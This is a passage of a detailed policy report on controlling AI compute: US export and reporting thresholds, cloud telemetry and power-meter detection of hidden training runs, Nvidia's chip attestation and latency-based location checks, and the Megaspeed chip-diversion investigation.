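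10²⁶ / (9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,200

A developer would therefore need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting them would cost about $210 million. Training with 8-bit numbers could take about half as many chips at the same utilization. Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Their other assumptions would give about 38,000 at the peak speed used here, so they probably assumed a slower chip.

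The November 2026 export rule sets a much lower threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, for restricted companies. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

| | Large training runs (2023 order) | Remote access (November 2026 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Total operations in one run | Speed of the chips available |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 12 million TPP |
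| Approximate hardware | 29,000 H100s for 100 days | 760 H100s for any length of time |
| Whose use counts | Any developer's, with cloud providers reporting foreign customers | Restricted companies' |
| What happens above it | Someone has to file a report | Someone needs a license |

The different units explain only part of the gap. The 2023 order also made owners report very large clusters, with a threshold based on speed: 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s. That is still 133 times as high as the threshold for remote access.

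The rest of the gap comes from the rules' different purposes. The 2023 order was meant to find the few training runs that might produce new and dangerous abilities, and a threshold of 760 H100s would have given officials reports on many ordinary projects. The export rule covers companies that can't buy even one H100 without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments, and by that standard 760 rented chips is already a large allowance.

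In a year, a cluster of that size could still perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a smaller model or adapt an existing one. It could also run finished models for many users. Egan and Heim thought that a Chinese company's use of a small number of advanced chips would pose little strategic risk. They recommended against a blanket ban on cloud access because they feared it would make US companies lose business and encourage China to build its own capacity. The November rule isn't a blanket ban, but its threshold is probably well below what they had in mind.

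### What bills and meters show

Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they already collect. The table simplifies their findings.

| Information | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and network addresses | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
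| Power use and traffic between machines | Which machines work together, and probably on what kind of task | To some extent, but the job probably slows down |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | The same, in more detail | To some extent, with the same penalty |
| Code, data and model settings | The exact job | Providers don't normally see this |

A provider can rule out a very large training run from the customer's bill alone. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 100 days could perform at most 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision, with every chip running at full speed throughout. But a bill large enough for 10²⁶ operations doesn't prove that a run of that size took place, because the customer may have divided its capacity among several projects or used much of it before the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much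 computing as that final run.

A provider can look at network traffic and power use to find out what its chips are doing. During training, the machines exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet, whereas a service that answers users' prompts communicates with it constantly. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load that can last for months. But when many chips pause together, a site's power use can fall toward 20% to 25% of its maximum within seconds and recover just as quickly. Power use during inference varies more randomly because it depends on user demand.

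Heim and colleagues review earlier experiments in which software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would be as accurate in a commercial cloud, because the experimenters mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to reports to a regulator.

A larger test has since given better results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine basic measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the detector. On the hardest workloads that were new to the detector, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

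The false alarms may be a bigger problem for an ordinary provider. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of the jobs that weren't training. If a provider checked 10,000 such jobs and ten secret training runs, it would get about 306 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, so about 97% of its alarms would be wrong. An alarm is therefore a good reason to question a customer, but not to suspend it. The provider could avoid most false alarms by checking only customers with enough chips for a significant training run.

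The provider also needs measurements it can trust. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant doesn't control the operating system, but a tenant that rents a whole machine does. The provider could instead put a sensor on the chip's power cable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that this method detected undisguised training on an H200 94% to 100% of the time. The disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The detector caught the hardest disguise only 30% to 74% of the time at first, and 48% to 88% of the time after it had learned from examples of disguised training.

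A provider can also ask customers what they are running and check the answer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check that compares the current a chip draws with earlier recordings of permitted work. The paper doesn't cover an opponent who keeps adjusting how a workload is disguised to get past the check.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a single power meter for a whole data center could detect, since a sensor on every chip would be impractical at a large site. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results together, so power use rises and falls about once a second. The exact rhythm drifts as parts slow down or heat up. The researchers tracked it with a method borrowed from sonar, using only two readings a second. They detected at least 96% of undisguised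 training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day they still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, a developer using the disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to get an equally good model. If the same were true of a 10²⁶-operation run, hiding it would add roughly $200 million to $560 million to the rent.

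These results come from simulated data centers. Other workloads with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector, and equipment that smooths a site's power use could weaken the signal. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, so none of these experiments tested a real cluster of the size regulators care about most.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't identify the client who receives the finished model. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), companies must now answer questions including who ultimately benefits from the computing. To find out, a provider needs ownership records and honest answers from customers about whether they resell computing or train models for others.

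### Privacy and trade secrets

Supporters of oversight respond to privacy concerns by arguing that providers already hold most of the necessary data and would not need to read anyone's code. To apply Egan and Heim's threshold, for example, a provider needs only the chip-hours on the customer's bill. Heim and colleagues add that the customers concerned are a few large companies, while laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals.

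This works well for billing data, but detailed measurements can be revealing. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. An AI developer would regard that structure as a trade secret. A provider should therefore take readings only as often as it needs to and delete them once it has classified the job. The identity checks would also leave the provider holding the home addresses and identification numbers of a customer's managers and owners.

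Foreign customers may worry more about governments than about the provider. Heim and colleagues point out that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. They suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Reports about customers in allied countries could go to those customers' own governments. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove a particular fact about a job, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else.

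### Customers who split their work or leave

A customer could try to stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by using several providers. If a developer trained a model for 20 days at each of five clouds in turn, using 29,000 H100s each time, no provider would see more than a fifth of that total, but each would see a cluster fast enough to reach the threshold in 100 days. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers record speed as well as total use. If the developer instead used all five clouds at once, with 5,800 chips at each, every bill would stand out less, but the slower connections between sites would make training harder.

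Providers could find more of these cases by comparing customer lists. US competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other, although officials have allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks. Egan and Heim also mention a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. The method wouldn't help if the customer used a different shell company at each provider.

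Splitting rentals across providers is easier under the export rule because its threshold is much lower. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers and seemingly stay below the limit with each. It couldn't easily combine the 2,100 chips for one training run, but it could use them to serve models to customers.

Strict checks might also drive customers to providers in other countries. The 2024 proposal covered US providers and their foreign resellers, so a customer who objected to it could have gone to a British company such as Nscale. Egan and Heim accept that the United States couldn't manage this alone for long, and they recommend an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues discuss a tougher option, requiring countries to adopt the checks to receive advanced chips. The United States has the leverage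 to try this, since American companies designed about 97% of the AI computing power in Voronoi's count for late 2025. But the requirement could give other countries another reason to look for different suppliers.

Some of the largest developers own their data centers and don't need a cloud provider. Both proposals would extend the checks to computing that a company uses itself, but the company would then be checking itself. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method to work even when the operator isn't trusted. An inspector could clamp a meter to the site's incoming power cable without relying on the company's software or staff.

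## How does a chip maker control its chips after the sale?

Nvidia says it can't switch off a chip it has sold. It can send staff to inspect the data center, refuse to supply more hardware, and get the owner to run monitoring software. It tightened all three measures during 2026, largely under pressure from the US government. Inspections and monitoring depend mostly on the threat of refusing supply, because a neocloud that wants to grow has to buy more chips from Nvidia.

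### How Fleet Intelligence checks a chip

Nvidia designed its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, mainly to help operators find GPUs that are overheating, failing or idle. It made the service generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud providers Lambda and IREN.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. It monitors the server, including the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and error codes, as well as the processor, disks, network and drivers (Nvidia, 2026). The agent streams this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. The agent can read a server's state but can't change it. Nvidia has published the source code, so an operator can check what data the agent sends.

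A separate check uses attestation, the chip's signed report on itself, to establish whether each GPU is genuine and unaltered. Nvidia's technical introduction to the service describes the process:

1. The agent asks the running GPU for measurements, which are typically short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
2. The GPU signs the measurements using a certificate on the chip that traces back to Nvidia.
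3. The agent sends the signed report to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. That service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware.
5. The GPU passes if they match and fails if they don't, and the result appears on the operator's dashboard.

Fleet Intelligence repeats the check every day, or whenever the operator asks. A pass is good evidence that a particular genuine chip is running approved firmware, because a copied serial number or an empty server case can't produce the signature. A failure is harder to interpret, because someone may have tampered with the chip or its firmware may just be out of date.

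The service supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without the signed check, so an inventory of those chips depends on what ordinary software reports. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers have already built a rough location check for the H100 that relies on the chip proving its identity.

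### Estimating location from network delay

Attestation identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", but the operator assigns them. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, new machines appear as unassigned until the operator puts them in a group, so the zone is the operator's own label.

The time a chip takes to answer a message provides more independent evidence. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number shows that it didn't prepare the answer in advance. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so:

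maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The next table uses a server in Singapore.

| Round trip | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore and nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Also Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Also Bangkok, Hong Kong or Shenzhen |

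The 10-millisecond response rules out a location in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. Even if part of the route were a radio link, which carries signals about 50% faster than fiber, the maximum distance would rise only to 1,500 km.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip in Singapore might take 30 milliseconds to reply because the network is congested or the cable route is indirect. The inspector can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time.

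Several servers give a better estimate than one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how an inspector can combine their measurements to find the region where the chip could be. If a server in Bangkok also got an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 1,000 km of both cities. That area includes Penang in northern Malaysia but not Kuala Lumpur, Singapore or Bangkok.

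The method works poorly near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there can rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip answers within about 1.4 milliseconds, including the time it spends signing the answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible within two to four years but relatively imprecise. For export controls, though, knowing the country is often enough.

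Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind and demonstrated it in private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. At the time, Nvidia mentioned only monitoring a fleet's "health, integrity, and inventory". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that Nvidia has since confirmed it is developing location checks based on communication delays between chips and Nvidia's servers.

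### What a located chip leaves unknown

A fast signed answer proves that a particular chip was within a certain distance at a certain moment, but it does not identify the tenant. A B200 near Singapore could pass every integrity check and location test while a company in Shanghai trained a model on it. The owner could also sell the server to another company in the same building without changing the results.

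A chip that stops responding may have broken down, lost its connection or been taken out of the country, so the lack of a response is a reason to inspect the site but doesn't prove diversion. All of these checks also depend on how well the chip protects its keys and firmware from someone with physical access to it.

The telemetry might reveal more about the work, because it includes some of the measurements that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training. Nvidia hasn't announced any plan to use the data this way.

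### Kill switches and China's objections

In 2025, some US policymakers and commentators suggested that exported chips should contain a kill switch to let someone disable them remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit such features. Nvidia repeated the denial when it announced its monitoring software that December, and added that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology.

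Nvidia's security argument is strong against remote shutdown. A hostile government would have good reason to seek control of a command that could disable every exported GPU, and a single stolen key might be enough to use it. The argument is weaker against location checks, which only collect information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also discusses a stronger design, which would be much closer to a kill switch, in which a chip determines its own location and limits its operation in a prohibited country.

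Chinese officials have objected on similar grounds. In July 2025, two months after members of Congress introduced a bill on chip tracking, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The authorities were worried about information leaks and backdoors that might allow remote access. They advised Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba to suspend their orders, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on the chip, according to *Nvidia halts H20 chip production after China cites security concerns* (Mukherjee, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's chips had never had backdoors.

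China also has a commercial reason to discourage purchases from Nvidia, because it is trying to develop its own chips. But a legal requirement that exported chips report to American servers would make Nvidia's assurances harder to believe. Customers in friendly countries might have the same worry, because even though they can read the agent's source code, their data still goes to a service run by an American company.

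### From voluntary tool to requirement

Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it unlikely to work as a control on smuggling, since an operator could decline to take part. The companies that opt in to such a tool are mostly those that are not smuggling chips.

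In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia now had to enroll to become Nvidia Cloud Partners. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) adds that the software did not, by default, require customers to share their chips' locations with Nvidia or the US government. An Nvidia spokesperson had said earlier that regulators who wanted such data would ask the users directly. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enroll to keep their status.

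On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. For US government audits, they will have to provide more information about where their chips are, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. The announcement came the day before Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was due to meet three House committees.

Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small share of the GPUs it has sold. By Voronoi's count, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025. If those were all B200s, each equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, Nvidia shipped about 1.3 million GPUs that quarter, or about 100,000 a week.

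Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will check locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties for refusing are. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to the provider.

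The agent also has to run on the server's operating system. A tenant that rents the whole machine controls that system, so the neocloud would need the tenant's cooperation or a clause in the contract. The requirement applies only to neoclouds. A university or manufacturer in Singapore that bought its own cluster would apparently not have to enroll, and neither would a company like CoreWeave, which is American but can build data centers abroad.

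### Visits after delivery

Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery to check whether the equipment is still where it should be. This extends checks that the Financial Times reported in July 2026, in which Nvidia employees visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed end users in Asia.

Visits and software can catch different problems. An inspector can ask to see a rental contract or talk to a tenant, which Fleet Intelligence cannot do. But an inspector sees the site on one day and may not be able to tell what is inside a closed case. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, allegedly using dummy server shells. A shell might fool someone counting cases, but attestation would show that no GPU was responding.

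Even an accurate count of chips doesn't show who is using them. Huang has said that Nvidia counted all its GPUs at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for suspected diversion, but the count couldn't show whose workloads they were running.

A new chief compliance officer will report to Huang and Nvidia's board, and a new national security team will assess risks from customers and products. Both could make inspections more systematic, but Nvidia hasn't said how many sites it will visit or how much warning it will give.

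### Which customers may buy, and whom they may serve

The sales policies are harder to document because Nvidia has published little about them. Most of what is known comes from people who spoke anonymously to news organizations.

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had introduced a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia. More than half of its previous customers there, particularly neoclouds, failed the first review and lost their authorization to buy AI chips, according to Nair's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. Nvidia had stepped up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan over the preceding months, with oversight from the US Commerce Department. Companies that failed could make changes and reapply, which gave Nvidia a way to change how they did business.

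Nvidia later told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, the Financial Times reported on November 3. Sales and regional teams passed on the instruction without written notice, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* says the teams began doing this in the summer and that the limit applies worldwide, but only to future contracts.

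The lack of written terms matters because some news reports describe the limit as a share of revenue and others as a share of computing capacity. Suppose a provider rents 480 of its 1,000 GPUs to Chinese companies at $4 an hour and the other 520 to European companies at $3. Its Chinese customers use 48% of the capacity but bring in 55% of the revenue, so the provider would meet the limit if it applies to capacity but break it if it applies to revenue.

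Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the policy to the news agency AFP, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. The company said only that US policy had long encouraged clouds built on American hardware to win business everywhere. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called for fair treatment of Chinese companies. Nvidia still sells less advanced chips in China and faces a competition case there, which may be one reason it avoided putting the limit in writing.

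The limit resembles the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) position that a data center needs a license if a restricted company uses more than half of the center's computing power. BIS published that interpretation only in November, months after Nvidia's sales teams started telling customers about the limit. Commerce Department officials were already involved in Nvidia's customer checks by July, so the limit and the interpretation may be connected.

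After BIS announced its remote-access rule on November 16, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further. CNBC reported that they had warned neoclouds that renting any capacity to Chinese companies would leave them unable to buy chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* attributes the claim to two people familiar with the matter. The next table compares the limits for a provider with a single site and only H100s.

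| H100s at the site | Chinese customers' share under Nvidia's reported limit | What the rule's threshold allows without a license | What sellers reportedly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 490 | 757 | None |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 757 | None |

Nvidia's limit rises with the provider's size while the legal threshold stays fixed, so Nvidia's limit is stricter below about 1,550 H100s and the law is stricter above that. The table leaves out BIS's separate test for a restricted company that uses more than half of a site.

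The sellers have an understandable reason to refuse everyone, because the new rule requires them to collect evidence about a data center's customer checks, and a provider without Chinese customers raises fewer questions. But refusing everyone might leave a Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway unable to rent even ten H100s, which the rule would normally allow. It isn't clear that Nvidia ordered this. Neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately answered CNBC's questions.

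Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that sellers also seemed to be looking for new buyers for GPUs originally meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. Sellers can probably find other buyers while chips are scarce, so refusing a customer costs them little, but they would lose more by doing so in a glut.

### The halt in Southeast Asia

In late November 2026, Nvidia reportedly stopped all shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their servers to be shipped, according to a Financial Times report republished by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The halt shows that Nvidia can control hardware even after it has passed to a server maker.

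Brazil, the only other country covered by BIS's new location-based license requirement, doesn't appear in reports of the halt. American companies are exempt from that requirement, but it is unclear whether Nvidia is letting their orders through.

The Financial Times' sources didn't know whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) describes it as temporary and cites a person familiar with the matter who said there was a mechanism for eventually releasing the orders. Nvidia hasn't given a date. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licenses, even though the 90-day deadline for existing rentals was already running.

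Even a short halt can do lasting damage. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project, and ByteDance might withdraw. Nvidia can apply this kind of pressure within days, but it also affects companies that have done nothing wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could abandon any of these policies, and they don't bind other chip makers. The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, and as of early December it was awaiting passage as part of the annual defense bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the act and two related measures had changed only minimally in the negotiations.

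The committee's text of the Chip Security Act requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would choose, and could require only inspections, with no signal from the chip. This explains why news reports disagree about whether the act requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says that it does, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says that it requires neither tracking nor remote shutdown from chip makers.

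The department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. It would then apply to chips when they are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The wording doesn't seem to cover chips already abroad that stay with the same user. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion. According to ZDNet Korea, the act would recognize existing business practices as security mechanisms, so Fleet Intelligence and Nvidia's site visits might count. The act would also let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements that could harm American competitiveness.

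Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, and argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice. Rehman, who has no legal training, also considers the deadlines much too long. The first objection is persuasive, though the department could fix this by specifying unannounced visits in its rules. A daily attestation check would also reduce how long chips could go missing unnoticed between inspections.

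The industry's main objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's announcement of November 30 supports his account, since the company would be unlikely to require customers worldwide to use a tool it thought couldn't work.

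Nvidia has also changed its public position on remote access. CNBC reported in late November that Nvidia had warned customers the Remote Access Security Act could expose cloud providers and their customers to legal action. On November 30, Nvidia said it would support legislation to formally authorize the new restrictions.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify that license before the chip could connect. This would be close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes, because withdrawing the license could make the chip unusable.

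## Can a chip maker be relied on to vet its own customers?

A chip maker probably can't be relied on to vet its customers by itself. Nvidia has better access to its customers than most governments do, but it also earns money from the sales it allows. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best public test so far. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list 17 months before the US government blacklisted it. But by then Megaspeed had received billions of dollars' worth of chips, and Nvidia kept telling the public that it had found no evidence of diversion. As of early December 2026, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, the US has announced no charges against it, and investigations continue in the United States and Singapore.

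### From a gaming company to a cloud company

Megaspeed was once the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. It was founded in 2015 and took its current name in March 2023, five months after the first US controls on AI chips, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Around then, 7Road sold it to a company controlled by the businesswoman Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang). In November 2023 she sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean.

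That same month, US rules began to require licenses for companies with Chinese parents. The timing may be a coincidence, since 7Road had already sold its stake, but when the requirement began, Megaspeed had a new owner who was Singaporean on paper.

Megaspeed probably held Nvidia Cloud Partner status. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed became a partner four days after the November sale. Megaspeed still claimed the status on its website in November 2026. Nvidia doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed when it granted the status or whether it has withdrawn it. If Bloomberg is right, Nvidia endorsed a company that had a new owner, no revenue that year and only $5.7 million in cash at year-end.

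Nvidia's compliance team looked into Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that the owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). But when reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office, they found two employees, one of whom said that most of the directors were based in China and most of the clients were Chinese.

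### Three figures for one company's purchases

News reports put the value of Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion, $4.6 billion or $13.3 billion. These figures cover different things.

| Value | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | The New York Times, October 2025 | Shipments to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, from June 2024 to June 2025 |
| At least $4.6 billion | Bloomberg, December 2025 | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia from 2023 to November 2025, about 136,000 GPUs |
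| $13.3 billion | Reuters, December 2026 | Contracts in Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025 |

The first two figures come from customs records, so they count hardware that crossed a border. Bloomberg's figure covers a second country and a longer period, and works out to about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for a chip and its share of a server.

The $13.3 billion is the value of contracts, not deliveries. The records behind it cover equipment orders, customer deposits, data center agreements and loans, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Some of the orders may never have been filled, and the same machines may appear more than once. The documents don't show any hardware reaching China.

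The entries suggest how a company with so little cash could buy so much. Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, and another an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so if the systems were similar, the deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware.

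Customers of other neoclouds also pay in advance, and at the time Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally. But paying the full price up front makes a rental much like a purchase, and a purchase would have needed a US license.

### The boxes in Malaysia

In September 2024, an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes. A company may not have had time to install it, but smugglers sometimes show hardware to an inspector and then ship it elsewhere. US officials passed their concerns to Nvidia, according to people familiar with the inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports Jensen Huang's testimony that he learned of a federal investigation "sometime in 2024".

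Megaspeed then bought most of its Nvidia processors in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the Diffusion Rule's license requirements were due to begin, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Nvidia already had reason to ask questions, though an honest company might also have hurried to beat that deadline.

That May, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which draws on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

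The statement doesn't explain Nvidia's decision. Huang later told senators that Nvidia had been inspecting shipments when "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

The ban may not have worked. Bloomberg's customs data show another batch of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs arriving in November 2025, five months after the ban. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says Megaspeed kept buying after the ban and has asked whether the ban covered the company's subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

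Intermediaries make such a ban harder to enforce. Most of Speedmatrix's imports up to mid-2025 came from Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it counts as an American company. A no-sell list works only if Nvidia also holds back deliveries by companies like Aivres, as it later did with server makers in Southeast Asia.

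### What Nvidia told the public

In October 2025, four months after the ban, an Nvidia spokesman said employees had visited Megaspeed that week, found no evidence of diversion and seen "a small commercial cloud". Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but didn't explain why.

In mid-November, Nvidia said the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. In the autumn of 2026, Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware.

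These assurances are hard to reconcile with what Nvidia's own teams had seen by December 2025. Inventory details shared with US officials showed only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in Megaspeed's data centers, although Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses but wouldn't say whether the numbers matched.

Nvidia's statements could still be true if tens of thousands of GPUs were in storage. But at $3 per GPU-hour, every 10,000 idle GPUs would have cost Megaspeed $720,000 a day in lost rent. Few companies would accept that for long during a shortage.

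### The blacklisting and the Senate hearing

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List. BIS will probably refuse any application for a license to supply them. BIS said the companies posed a significant risk of diverting advanced computing products, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. This judgment about risk doesn't establish that any of them broke the law.

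McGuire argued that the listing would have little effect on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because BIS left out a designation that extends its reach to more foreign-made goods. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips, so the listing should still cut Megaspeed off from them.

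Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 and got the job back on the day of the blacklisting. On December 3, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that it had found no proof against Megaspeed.

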